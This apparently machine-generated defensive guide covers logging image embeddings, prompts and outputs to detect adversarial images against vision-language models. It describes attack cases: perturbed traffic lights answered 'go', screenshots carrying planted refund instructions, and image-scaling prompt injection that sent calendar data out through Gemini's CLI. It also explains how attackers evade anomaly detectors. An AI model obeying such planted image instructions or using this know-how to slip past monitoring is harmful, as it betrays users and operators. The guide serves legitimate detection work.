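# Logging image embeddings and model outputs to detect adversarial images in deployed multimodal systems

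## How an adversarial image affects a multimodal system, and what an embedding records

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, or scores how well an image and a text match. Companies use these models to read charts, follow camera feeds, answer shoppers' questions about a photograph and operate desktop software from screenshots. Many of the images come from people the operator does not know. An adversarial image is one created or altered to make the model produce an output its operator does not want. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* traces the problem to 2014, when researchers found that pixel changes too faint for a person to notice could make an image classifier label a series of different pictures "ostrich".

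Before a vision-language model answers, its vision encoder turns the image into one or more vectors (lists of numbers), called the image embedding. An operator can store the embedding with the model's response and later search these records for images that someone crafted to manipulate the model. Whether the search can succeed depends on how the attack affects the embedding, which varies a good deal between attacks.

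### From the uploaded picture to the response

PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google DeepMind, is a convenient example because its layout is public and simple. *PaliGemma 2* (Steiner, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) describes versions of the model that accept square images of 224, 448 or 896 pixels a side, so software first resizes the user's image. The vision encoder, SigLIP, then divides the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and produces one vector for each square. The smallest image size gives 16 rows of 16 squares, or 256 vectors, and the larger sizes give 1,024 and 4,096. SigLIP was trained to match images to captions, so images with similar content tend to get similar vectors.

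A linear projection, essentially a multiplication by a fixed matrix W, then converts each vector into the format that the language model (here Gemma 2) uses for tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. If the encoder turns the resized image x into vectors v₁ … vₙ, the projection turns each vᵢ into an image token tᵢ = W·vᵢ. The image tokens and the tokens of the user's text form a single sequence, and Gemma 2 generates its response by continuing that sequence one token at a time.

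The encoder processes only the image, and the user's question enters the system afterwards. The same photograph therefore produces the same embedding whether the user wants a caption or driving advice. The embedding does not record the question or the model's reply, so an operator who wants them has to store them separately. Some designs combine image and text earlier. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes "fused" models such as ALBEF, in which a further encoder produces a joint embedding that does depend on the text.

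PaliGemma 2 also has no single vector for the whole image. Getting one requires pooling the 256 or more vectors, for instance by averaging them, but an average no longer shows where in the image something odd was. Models built to match images with text, such as CLIP, output one vector per image.

### A red light that means "go"

NVIDIA's engineers gave PaliGemma 2 a photograph of a red traffic light and asked, "should I stop or go?" The model answered "stop". They then changed the pixels slightly and asked the same question, and the model answered "go". The model gives every possible next token a raw score and, in this set-up, always picks the highest. For the altered image, "go" scored about 13.7, well above "stop" at about 5.6.

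The same approach produced the answer "eject", which the designers of a driving application probably wouldn't have planned for. An older image classifier could only choose from a fixed list of labels, but a vision-language model can output anything in its vocabulary. Someone reading a log can see that "eject" looks wrong, but "go" is an ordinary answer to the question, and they can only recognize it as a mistake if they also know that the light was red.

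The demonstration covers one scene and assumes an attacker who has a full copy of the model and knows the exact question in advance, so it gives little evidence of how often such an attack would work against a closed commercial service. The question, the model and the rule for choosing tokens all stayed the same, and the altered pixels could affect the answer only through the image vectors. A changed answer therefore proves that the embedding changed, although pooling could hide some of the change. The changed embedding may still not be unusual. The operator almost never has the clean original for comparison, only a stock of other people's images, so the change helps detection only if it makes the altered image stand out from that stock.

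### Which attacks should leave an unusual embedding

A faint perturbation, like the one in the traffic-light case, makes small changes to many pixels that are invisible or nearly so. OWASP, a software-security foundation, warns in *Input threats*, part of its AI security guide, that methods that look for deviations will often miss these images because attackers design them to resemble normal input. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion by examining the embedding instead of the image. They found that the embeddings of clean images are strongly anisotropic, meaning that they vary a lot along a few directions and very little along the rest, and that this is more pronounced in vision-language models than in a conventional image classifier. Attacks are not constrained to this pattern and tend to push the embedding in directions that clean images seldom take.

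A line of algebra shows why that should increase distance. Let z be the embedding of the clean image, d the displacement that the attack causes, and u the embedding of some other clean image picked at random. Then

‖z + d − u‖² = ‖z − u‖² + 2 d·(z − u) + ‖d‖²

The last term is always positive. The middle term can be positive or negative, but if the displacement is unrelated to where the other clean images lie, it averages out to about zero and the altered image ends up farther from them than the original was. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues prove a similar result for expected distance, under stated assumptions about the shape of the clean embeddings, and build four outlier scores on it (from nearest-neighbour distance, local intrinsic dimensionality, Mahalanobis distance and kernel density). Because expected distance is an average, the result gives good reason to think that faintly perturbed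 images will be unusual as a group, but doesn't guarantee that any one of them will be. It also doesn't resolve OWASP's further warning that some attackers craft their images specifically to get past anomaly detection.

Visible patches confine the change to one region, which can look as strange as the attacker likes, such as a sticker on an object or a banner advertisement in a web page that an automated assistant views as a screenshot. NVIDIA found its own patches brittle, since placement, lighting, shadows and camera noise all affected them, and thought they were unlikely to work as physical stickers. OWASP says patches may still produce detectable anomalies, which seems right for a large patch but is less clear for a small one. A patch of 56 by 56 pixels in the corner of a 224-pixel image covers 16 of PaliGemma 2's 256 squares, about 6% of the picture, and a plain average over all the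 vectors could badly dilute its effect. The encoder passes information between squares, so the effect need not stay in the corner, but how far it spreads has to be measured.

In a text-in-image attack, the image contains an instruction or a false label, and the model reads it as it was designed to read any text. The attack needs no pixel-level manipulation. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) tested two general-purpose embedding models on images of written instructions. They found that as the writing became more legible, the embedding of the image moved closer to the embedding of the same words supplied as text. So the embedding reflects the text in an image. But if a model handles receipts, street signs and screenshots every day, its reference set (the stored embeddings of images the operator believes clean) will include many embeddings of images with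 text, so text alone won't make an image unusual. The test images also contained only text on a plain background, and one hostile line in a crowded screenshot is a much smaller part of what a pooled vector summarises. There is therefore little reason to expect a high outlier score for this kind of attack, unless the service normally receives no text. The finding suggests comparing an image's embedding with the embeddings of particular texts instead.

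Some attacks target the embedding itself, altering an image so that its embedding lands near that of something else. Every system that relies on the embedding then treats the image as that other thing. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on ImageBind, an encoder that puts images, text and sound into one shared space. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. Clean images averaged a similarity of 0.09 with the text the attacker had chosen. After an alteration that left no visible difference, that similarity rose to 0.72, while similarity to the image's own clean embedding fell from 1 to 0.11.

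The attack also affected a downstream generator, which draws a new picture from an embedding. When the generator worked from the altered images, a classifier assigned its pictures to the attacker's target 62% of the time and never to the true content. The generator preserved the true content of clean images only 42% of the time, but this normal loss is unlikely to explain the drop to zero. Run directly on the altered images, the classifier still identified the true content 77% of the time, compared with 85% before the attack. A check on one component can therefore look nearly normal even when the embedding has changed almost completely.

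Whether that embedding stands out depends on where it lands. If it lands among ordinary images of the target content, its distances to the reference set are also ordinary, because the middle term in the formula above is now negative and cancels the last one. The log would then show a normal embedding of the wrong content, and an operator could find the mismatch only by looking at the picture or using a second encoder that the attack does not fool. But the attacker may push the embedding too close to the target text. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* that an altered image can match its target text more closely than any natural image matches its caption. Earlier work on CLIP, summarised by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, found that image and text embeddings lie on separate shells, with a gap between them even when picture and caption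 agree. An image that closes this gap is therefore suspicious, but an operator who measures only distance to other images might not notice it.

### Out-of-distribution does not mean adversarial

An image is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data a chosen reference set represents. OWASP's definition uses the model's training data as the reference set. Operators who did not train the model will usually have to use their own past traffic instead, so the same image can be out-of-distribution for one service and routine for another.

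Suppose a shop runs an assistant that answers questions about photographs of shoes, lamps and jackets, and a customer uploads a chest X-ray by mistake. Nothing in the reference set resembles the X-ray, so its embedding lies far from all the others and any reasonable outlier score will be high, even though no one has attacked the system. The same X-ray would not stand out in a hospital's system, where the reference set would contain similar images.

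Suppose another customer sends the assistant a screenshot of an order page, similar to thousands the shop has on file. The screenshot has an added instruction to approve a refund near the bottom, in the same type as the delivery terms. Of the two customers' images, this is the adversarial one, but its embedding falls among those of the other order pages and its outlier score is low. OWASP notes that anomalous input is not always malicious and that malicious input can look normal.

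An image is out-of-distribution relative to a collection of other images, and an investigator can compute this from embeddings alone. Whether the image is adversarial depends on what it makes the model do and whether someone intended that effect. To judge this, the investigator needs the model's response, the image itself and often the history of the account that sent it. Harmless out-of-distribution images are also common. OWASP gives the example of a driving system that encounters a newly released car model. A shop that starts selling garden furniture will likewise receive many such images in the first week.

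### True positives, false positives and AUC

Since the scores are imperfect, anyone who relies on them needs a way to say how imperfect. Imagine ten test images, five adversarial and five clean, to which a detector has given outlier scores from 1 to 10:

| Outlier score | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | adversarial | adversarial | clean | adversarial | adversarial | clean | clean | adversarial | clean | clean |

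If the operator flags every image that scores 7 or more, the detector catches three of the five adversarial images (a true-positive rate of 60%) and wrongly flags one of the five clean ones (a false-positive rate of 20%). Lowering the threshold to 3 catches all five adversarial images but also flags three clean ones, which raises the false-positive rate to 60%. A threshold of 9 flags no clean images but catches only two adversarial ones. Both rates are needed to judge the detector. At a false-positive rate of 20%, a service that receives 10,000 clean images a day would get 2,000 false alerts.

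AUC ("area under the curve") measures the detector's performance without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The five adversarial and five clean images make 25 pairs. The adversarial images with scores of 10 and 9 each outscore all five clean images, those with 7 and 6 each outscore four, and the one with 3 outscores two. The adversarial image scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

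Detectors with the same AUC can perform differently at a given false-positive rate. A second detector might give its highest score to a clean image, the next five to the adversarial images and the lowest four to the remaining clean ones. Its AUC is also 80%, but it can't catch any attacks without raising at least one false alarm, while the first detector can catch two. At a false-positive rate of 20%, the second detector catches all five attacks and the first at most four. An operator who can tolerate very few false alarms should therefore ask for the true-positive rate at a stated low false-positive rate and not rely on AUC alone.

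### Where a log belongs in incident response

Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the standard American guide to handling security incidents. Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaces the older four-phase cycle with six "Functions". Govern, Identify and Protect correspond to the old preparation phase; Detect covers detection and analysis; Respond and Recover cover containment, eradication and recovery. Systems write the log under Protect, which includes generating records and making them available for monitoring, before anyone knows which image will matter. Staff and software read it under Detect, when they look for anomalies and decide whether these amount to an incident, and again under Respond, when investigators work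 out the sequence of events and its root cause. Lessons go to the improvement category of Identify, which replaced the old post-incident phase and informs all six Functions. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, applies the same Functions to AI systems and includes "adversarial evasion" and "model fooling" among the incidents to prepare for. Its example of model fooling is a piece of tape on a speed-limit sign that makes a car misread the number.

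## What to record for each image and response

Much of the data an investigator will want about an image disappears within seconds of the response. The resized copy exists only in the model server's memory, the server discards the embedding once the language model has used it, and an output filter may replace the response before the user sees it. The operator has to decide which of these to keep before knowing which images will be investigated.

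### The fields of one record

Suppose a customer sends the shop's assistant the order-page screenshot with the planted instruction, and the assistant approves a refund. The table lists the fields the log should contain for that exchange and what an investigator could learn from each.

| Field | What to store | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Request, session and account IDs | Which messages, tool calls and other images belong with this one |
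| Time | Arrival of the request and end of the response | The order of events, and which configuration was live |
| Image source | User upload, web page, screenshot or tool result | Whether the account holder chose the image or merely came across it |
| Hash of the original file | A cryptographic fingerprint of the uploaded bytes | Whether the identical file arrived before, and from whom |
| Image as the model received it | The pixels after resizing and cropping | What the model had to work with |
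| Preprocessing | Software library and version, resizing method, target size | How to produce the same pixels from the original file |
| Embedding | At least one pooled vector | How unusual the image was for this service, and which images resemble it |
| Model versions | Checksums of the vision encoder and the language model | Which embeddings are comparable, and which model to use for a replay (running the stored input again) |
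| Prompts | System prompt, user prompt and earlier messages, in order | Whether the words alone could explain the response |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, seed and similar values | Whether the response could have been a chance result |
| Raw response | The output before any filter or formatting | What the model produced, as opposed to what the user saw |
| Tool calls | Tool, arguments, result and who approved the call | What happened outside the conversation |
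| Filter decisions | Each filter's version, score and action | Which safeguards checked the exchange, and with what result |

The identifiers matter because one response can depend on several messages. An image sent in the first message may affect an answer ten messages later, so the record of each request should list every image in the conversation at that point. The software can store each image once and refer to it by its hash. An agent (a model that acts through software tools) may also collect images on its own by taking screenshots or opening web pages. The account holder may then be the victim of an attack, so the log needs to show where each image came from.

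A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file's bytes, and changing a single byte gives a completely different string. If a customer later hands over a file, the hash can confirm that it is the one the service received, even if the operator has deleted its own copy. Hashes can't link near-copies, so if an attacker sends two hundred versions of a picture with slightly different pixels, the log will contain two hundred unrelated hashes. Many of the embeddings, however, will probably be close together.

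The sampling settings help an investigator tell an attack from an unlucky draw. Many services don't always pick the highest-scoring token. They draw one at random, with probabilities that depend on the raw scores sᵢ and on the temperature T, which controls how random the choice is:

P(i) = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

An investigator needs both the temperature and the leading token scores to judge whether a wrong answer could be due to chance. In NVIDIA's altered traffic-light image, "go" outscored "stop" by about 8.1. At a temperature of 1, that would put the odds at e^8.1, or roughly 3,300 to 1, so chance would be a poor explanation for the wrong answer. If the gap had been only 0.5, the lower-scoring word would still have come up in about 38% of draws, and a single odd answer would be weak evidence of manipulation. CoSAI includes a confidence score in its list of attributes to log, but associates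 both very low and unusually high values with possible manipulation. Confidence is therefore hard to use as an alarm, though it is still useful for investigating afterwards.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, has fields for temperature, the token limit, the random seed and several other settings. Reusing a seed makes the same result more likely but doesn't guarantee it. CoSAI recommends preserving the raw output because a model generally won't produce exactly the same output twice. A replay shows how the model tends to behave but may not reproduce the original response.

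The log should also store the model's response as it was before any filtering. If a filter replaced "refund approved" with an apology and the log kept only the apology, an investigator would conclude that the screenshot had no effect. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020, still updated), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, recommends logging the decisions of guardrails, which are the filters and checks between users, models and tools.

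For tool calls, OWASP suggests recording the tool's name, its arguments, the target, the identity that made the call, and whether a person approved it. It allows operators to hash or summarise the arguments, but that would be a mistake for a refund tool, because the investigator needs to read the amount and the destination. OWASP also suggests keeping the model's stated reasoning where the service exposes it, but cautions that this reasoning is itself model output and may not reflect the computation behind the action.

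The operator also needs a history of changes to the system, such as new or withdrawn model versions, edited prompts, and altered detectors. OWASP recommends logging these changes as separate events. The record for each image and response can then hold the system prompt's version number instead of its full text.

### When the uploaded image differs from the one the model received

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images that look harmless at full size but show written instructions once software shrinks them for the model. The security firm demonstrated this on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and API and Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on another company's product, Genspark. In a demonstration with Gemini's command-line tool, a user uploaded such an image, and the model sent data from the user's Google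 Calendar to an outside email address. The tool was configured to approve every tool call automatically, and the user had no preview of the smaller image. Google's Vertex AI Studio showed only the full-size image. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* notes that image-scaling attacks are not new, and Trail of Bits says earlier ones mainly targeted older vision systems that required a fixed image size.

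For images that matter, the operator should keep both the original file and the resized image given to the model. If the log contains only the original, an investigator finds a harmless-looking picture next to a record of calendar data leaving the company, and may wrongly conclude that the picture had nothing to do with it. Keeping only the resized image is better, because it contains the instruction the model read, but it doesn't show that anyone hid the instruction. Comparing the two versions shows that the instruction was hidden, which is good evidence of intent.

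Storing the original and resizing it again later may not reproduce the image the model received. Trail of Bits notes that three resizing methods are in common use and that software libraries implement the same method differently. An investigator working from a log entry such as "bicubic, 448 pixels" may produce a slightly different picture in which the hidden text doesn't appear. The log should include the library, its version and its settings, but storing the resized pixels avoids the problem.

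The software that computes embeddings for monitoring should also take its pixels from the same step as the model. If it fetches the original and resizes it independently, it may embed an image the model never received. The stored copy needs a lossless format such as PNG, because JPEG compression alters the fine detail that makes up a faint perturbation.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking images. An operator who can do this has only one version of each image to log.

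### Which vectors to keep

A multimodal model converts an image into several numerical forms as it produces a response, and an operator who runs the model can store any of them. The calculations below assume two bytes per number and a vision encoder that divides a 336-pixel image into 24 × 24 = 576 patches (the squares described earlier). The encoder produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch and a pooled embedding of 768 numbers. The calculations also assume a language model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token.

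| What to store | Size per image | A million images a day |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled embedding (768 numbers) | 1.5 kB | 1.5 GB |
| Averages over a 4 × 4 grid of regions | 33 kB | 33 GB |
| Patch-level vectors (576 × 1,024) | 1.2 MB | 1.2 TB |
| Vectors after projection (576 × 4,096) | 4.7 MB | 4.7 TB |
| Hidden state of one token at one layer | 8.2 kB | 8.2 GB |
| Hidden states of all image tokens at all layers | 151 MB | 151 TB |
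| The resized image itself, uncompressed | 0.34 MB | 0.34 TB |

The pooled embedding takes 768 × 2 = 1,536 bytes, which is small enough for any service to store. The patch-level vectors take 576 × 1,024 × 2 = 1,179,648 bytes, 768 times as much.

A pooled vector is enough to find similar images and compute an outlier score, but it dilutes small adversarial patches. Here a 56-pixel sticker covers 16 of the 576 vectors, or 2.8% of a plain average. Averaging separately over each region of a 4 × 4 grid is a reasonable compromise. Each region contains 36 vectors, so a sticker inside one region makes up 44% of that region's average. A sticker split equally across four regions makes up 11% of each average.

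The operator also has to check which vectors the pooled embedding comes from. Some vision-language models take patch vectors from an earlier layer of the encoder and never use the encoder's pooled output. An attack could in principle alter the vectors that reach the language model without changing that output much. Pooling the vectors that the language model uses is safer, and the operator should record the layer and the pooling method. The operator should also store the pooled vector at its original length, because scaling every vector to length one discards information that some outlier scores need.

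The language model receives the vectors after projection, which can change the distances between them. Suppose the projection matrix W doubles the first coordinate of a vector and divides the second by ten. A displacement of (0, 5) shrinks from 5 to 0.5, while a displacement of (1, 0) grows from 1 to 2, so the originally smaller displacement changes the language model's input more. Storing both sets of vectors is still unnecessary, because anyone with the patch vectors and the right version of W can compute the projected ones. Because W is linear, projecting the average patch vector gives the same result as averaging the projected vectors. Some models use a small neural network in place of W, and for those the average has to be computed after projection.

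Hidden states are the vectors that the language model computes at each layer as it processes the image and the text. Unlike the encoder's vectors, they can reflect how the image and the question interact. That could help detect text-in-image attacks, where the picture may be ordinary. But the hidden state at the last token before the response also changes with the user's question and the system prompt, so an unusual question can be mistaken for an unusual image. An operator who stores hidden states will need reference sets that match the prompts as well as the images.

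The resized image in the last row of the table takes up less than a third of the space of its patch vectors, since it contains 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 colour values at one byte each. With that image, the prompts and the model's weights, an investigator can recompute any other row of the table, apart from small rounding differences between machines. It therefore makes sense for most services to store a pooled embedding for every image and the resized image for some of them, and to compute patch vectors only when an investigation needs them. A service that has to delete images quickly for privacy reasons can't recompute anything afterwards, so it has a stronger reason to store the regional averages.

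### Full images for part of the traffic

Original image files take up far more space than embeddings. If they average 2 MB, a million images a day take up 2 TB. If a detector flags 1% of them, keeping only those and a random 1% of the rest reduces this to about 40 GB a day.

An operator that kept only flagged images would have no record of the attacks its detector missed, and couldn't estimate how often it misses them. It would also have no reference set of ordinary traffic. The refund screenshot, for instance, would probably have a low outlier score, so the operator would lose it. An operator should therefore also keep every image from sessions in which the model could spend money, send messages or read private data, whatever the image's score.

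Random selection is good at revealing campaigns but poor at preserving any particular image. If the operator keeps each image with probability p, the chance of keeping at least one of k images is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 1%, that is 63% for 100 images and 95% for 300. OWASP estimates that an attacker who doesn't know the model needs thousands of queries to find an evasion. A 1% sample of 3,000 such queries would contain about 30 of them, but would have only a 1% chance of including the one that finally worked. Selecting 1% of sessions instead would take the same amount of storage and preserve the full sequence of images in each selected session, but an attacker who used a single session would have a 99% chance of leaving no images in the sample.

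Many tracing systems decide at the start of a request whether to record it, so they can't take a suspicious response or tool call into account. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that software should supply for this decision, such as the operation, provider, requested model and server address, all of which are known before the response. It partly solves the problem by allowing a separate routine to upload prompts and responses whether or not the tracing system keeps the rest of the record. An operator could also keep every resized image for a few days, then delete the ones nobody has flagged. Three days of images would take about 1 TB and allow time for fraud checks to finish and customer complaints to arrive.

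### Embeddings from different encoder versions

The individual numbers in an embedding have no fixed meaning. Training places similar images close together, but a second round of training can produce an equally good arrangement in which every vector points in a different direction. For example, an update might rotate the whole space by 90 degrees, moving the embedding of a shoe photograph from (1, 0) to (0, 1). If the new encoder processes every image, the distances between images stay the same and similarity search works as well as before. But the old and new embeddings of the same photograph have a cosine similarity of 0.

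If the operator compares new images with the old reference set, nearly all of them will look out-of-distribution on the day of the update. The software may not report an error, since the vectors still contain 768 numbers. Real updates also change embeddings in more complicated ways than a rotation, so the operator can't count on a simple correction.

Each record needs a version label for the encoder as well as its name, because a company that fine-tunes a whole vision-language model may change the encoder's weights and still call it SigLIP. A cryptographic checksum of the model file makes a good label, and MITRE also recommends verifying these checksums to detect tampering. A change in the resizing software can shift embeddings too, so the operator should treat it as a new version until tests show that the shift is negligible.

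After an encoder update, the service needs a new reference set. An operator who kept the images behind the old set can run them through the new encoder in a single batch, though this requires the originals if the new encoder accepts larger images. An operator who kept only the embeddings has to collect new traffic and has no trusted baseline in the meantime. The old embeddings can still be compared with one another to investigate earlier incidents, but they can't be compared with those of images that arrive after the update.

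### Customers of a closed API

Many companies send images to another company's model over an API and receive only text, so they have no embedding to log. The omission of embeddings is partly deliberate. MITRE recommends limiting a model's outputs to what the application requires, which may mean withholding embeddings and confidence scores. OWASP explains that many attacks rely on detailed output.

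Customers usually substitute a separate encoder for the provider's, running an open model such as CLIP only for monitoring. They can use it to embed each image before sending the image to the provider. These embeddings are enough to detect unfamiliar content, find near-copies and compare images with particular texts. Customers also decide when to update the encoder, so changes to the provider's model don't invalidate the reference set.

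A separate encoder, such as CLIP, can't show how an image affected the provider's own encoder. An attacker who alters pixels to mislead the provider's encoder has no particular reason to mislead CLIP, and the same change may barely move CLIP's embedding. In the ImageBind experiment by Akbarian and colleagues, a classifier that examined the altered images directly was nearly as accurate as before the attack. If a monitoring encoder had been affected as little as that classifier, most of these images would have looked normal in the logs.

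Some perturbations carry over from one model to another, and only tests against the provider's model can show how many. Without those tests, a low outlier score from a separate encoder is good evidence that the image's visible content is ordinary, but weak evidence that the provider's model interpreted it correctly. A mismatch between the response and the separate encoder's interpretation of the image is suspicious, so it can be a useful signal.

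Customers can't see the provider's resized image, and Trail of Bits demonstrated its image-scaling attack on Gemini's API, among other systems. As a partial remedy, customers can shrink images to a size that the provider documents as needing no further reduction, then send and log the smaller copies. If shrinking an image reveals hidden text, the customer's own filters and staff can read it in the logged copy.

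A general model name can refer to different models in different months, so the customer should store both the name of the model it requested and the name of the model that responded. OpenTelemetry has a separate field for each ("gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" in its example).

### What published guidance covers

An operator could follow the main published guidance, from CoSAI, and still be unable to investigate the traffic-light image. CoSAI's table of attributes has twelve entries, including prompt text, completion text, model version and tool calls, but no image or image embedding. The definition of prompt text allows for a "structured request", which could contain a picture. A separate list of baseline telemetry includes "embedding and vector database query patterns", which probably refers to systems that search stored documents. The table also includes drift metrics, which measure how inputs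 change over time. Computing these for images requires turning the images into numbers first, so following this part of the guidance for a vision-language model implies keeping some kind of embedding.

OWASP goes somewhat further in its section on monitoring use. It lists "input content", which covers pictures as well as text, and preprocessing steps, which would include resizing. It doesn't mention the image that results from those steps, or its embedding. OWASP says only that logs "may include" the listed items, depending on legal, privacy and technical constraints.

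MITRE's catalogue entry on telemetry logging, AML.M0024, recommends recording inputs and outputs and, for agents, intermediate steps, data access and tool use. Another entry, AML.M0015, is more relevant to embeddings because it proposes detecting adversarial inputs with statistical tests, auxiliary models and analysis of the input distribution. It applies to "predictive" AI, such as image classifiers, and doesn't clearly cover vision-language models that write text, though its techniques should still apply to their vision encoders. It covers detection before the model runs and doesn't specify what to keep afterwards. RAND, a research institute, includes continuous monitoring for unusual inputs and outputs in a list of security controls. For images, this requires some record of what is usual.

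OpenTelemetry gives the most specific guidance on format. It leaves out prompts and responses by default because they are sensitive and often large. For production systems, it recommends storing them separately and putting a reference in the trace. In OpenTelemetry's Python code, a message can include an image as raw bytes or refer to it by a file identifier. An example in *Multimodal Telemetry Messages*, from the documentation for the agent framework tRPC-Agent-Go, refers to the image by its URL. A URL on someone else's website is a poor record because the owner can replace or delete the image. OpenTelemetry also has a record type for embeddings, but it describes calls to a separate embedding service and stores the vector's number of dimensions, not its values.

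The table compares the four. The MITRE column combines its logging and guardrail entries.

| | CoSAI | OWASP | MITRE | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response | Yes | Yes | Yes | Optional, off by default |
| Image | Not named | As input content | As an input | Optional, as bytes or a reference |
| Image after resizing | No | Preprocessing steps only | No | No |
| Image embedding | No | No | No | Vector length only |
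| Model version | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vision encoder version | No | No | No | No |
| Sampling settings | As "parameters" | As "parameters" | No | Yes |
| Tool calls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with arguments optional |
| Filter decisions | As incident findings | Yes | Yes | No dedicated field |

OpenTelemetry's conventions may change. They still have "development" status, and according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice they now have their own repository. For now, an operator who builds on them has to add fields for the resized image, the embedding, the encoder's checksum and the filter decisions. The code that fills the first three usually has to run inside the model server, because OpenTelemetry's records describe the call from the client's side and the client normally handles only the original image.

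## Protecting the log: privacy, retention and integrity

A log with all these fields holds customers' pictures, their questions and the model's replies, so it would be valuable to a thief or a curious employee. Deleting the images and keeping only the embeddings would not remove the risk, because software can recover a good deal of information about an image from its embedding, even though a person can't see a face or a bank statement in 768 numbers. How much it can recover depends on which vectors the operator stored and which encoder produced them.

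### What an embedding reveals about an image

*Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate captions for images from their pooled embeddings. The researchers fitted a matrix on 10,000 images to translate embeddings from CLIP and from models by Google, Cohere and Nomic into the space of an encoder they controlled. They then looked up the closest descriptive tags and had a language model turn the tags into a caption. In a test on 500 everyday photographs, the captions scored nearly 50 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences, when compared with captions generated from the photographs' true tags, and between 10 and 30 when compared with captions written by people.

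Chen and colleagues also report a score above 20 after fitting the matrix on a single image, but this doesn't support their conclusion that one leaked example is enough. A matrix fitted to one pair of vectors turns every embedding into a multiple of the same vector, so every photograph gets practically the same tags. The 20 points mostly reflect how similar captions are to one another, and the leak is the rise from about 20 to nearly 50. That is still enough to learn that a picture shows, say, a child on a hospital bed.

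Patch-level vectors reveal more. *TrustCLIP* (Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed images from those produced by CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, using an image generator trained for the task. The reconstructions kept the layout and people's poses, along with their apparent gender, skin tone, age and expression, but were not exact copies. On a set of indoor and outdoor scenes, the average PSNR was 13.6 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 21% of the full brightness range. A reconstructed face may be an invented one with the right age and colouring. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) supports this reading, since its CLIP-based generator preserved appearance much better than identity.

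Documents are a bigger worry for a service that receives receipts and screenshots. In *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) attacked a document-search model that is built on a vision-language model rather than CLIP and stores about 1,200 vectors per page. After training on about 683,000 public pages, their generator reconstructed 2,000 unseen pages from their vectors well enough for text-recognition software to recover 47% of the words. Returning the most similar training page instead recovered 23%, because documents of the same kind share vocabulary. The difference was larger for numbers, capitalised words and acronyms, at 45% compared with 15%. The same attack recovered only 8% of the words on a second search model, so these figures don't apply to every encoder.

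Merging each page's vectors into a third or a ninth as many cut the share of words recovered to about 8%. This is encouraging for operators who store averages, but Liu and colleagues merged vectors from different parts of the page, whereas averages over a 4 × 4 grid keep their positions. Sixteen averages contain much less detail than the 137 vectors left per page after the heaviest merging, but the experiment didn't test whether such averages can be inverted. Storing the vectors in random order gave little protection. A second model predicted their original positions, and the reconstructed page could then be matched to the correct original, among 19,252, in 93.5% of cases.

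Someone with a stolen log can check whether it includes a picture they already have, without reconstructing anything, by running the picture through the same public encoder and looking for a matching vector. This also works when the log holds only a single pooled vector for the image. Leaving the encoder's name out of the record would hardly help, because Liu and colleagues picked the right encoder out of 13 public ones every time from the vectors of one page.

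Updating the encoder can also change the privacy risk. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, compared SigLIP with its successor SigLIP2 and found that encoders trained on image-based tasks retain significantly more of the picture than encoders trained only to match images with text. Operators who also store the model's replies as vectors face a similar problem. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, recovered 47% of short health-related instructions from a commercial text model's embeddings, with every character correct except for capitalization and spacing.

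### Recognising people and their attributes

Face-recognition software uses embeddings made to tell people apart. George, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, measured how well general-purpose embeddings do the same job. They trained a simple classifier to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, set it to accept almost no false matches, and tested it on people absent from its training data. On celebrity photographs, it recognised 16% to 20% of true matches with CLIP embeddings and about 94% with embeddings from a face-recognition encoder. Attempts to reconstruct a recognisable face succeeded 67% to 100% of the time with face-recognition embeddings and almost never with CLIP's.

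The researchers work for Persona, an identity-verification company. Their figures are less precise than they look, because the target was one false match in 10,000 and the celebrity test had only about 6,400 non-matching pairs, too few to measure so low a rate. The target suits a search through millions of strangers, but an employee who wants to know which of thirty colleagues appears in a photograph can tolerate many more false matches. CLIP embeddings may therefore identify people more often in that situation.

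Embeddings can reveal attributes such as sex and age even when they don't reveal identity. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) reports no clear grouping by sex or age in plots of X-ray embeddings, yet classifiers predicted both better than chance. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested encoders for brain scans, and classifiers inferred sex with a balanced accuracy between 68% and 95%, where guessing gives 50%. The encoders that best hid which scans came from the same patient were not always the ones that best hid sex, so an operator who has tested only for identity can't assume that other traits are safe.

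### Altering the vectors before storage

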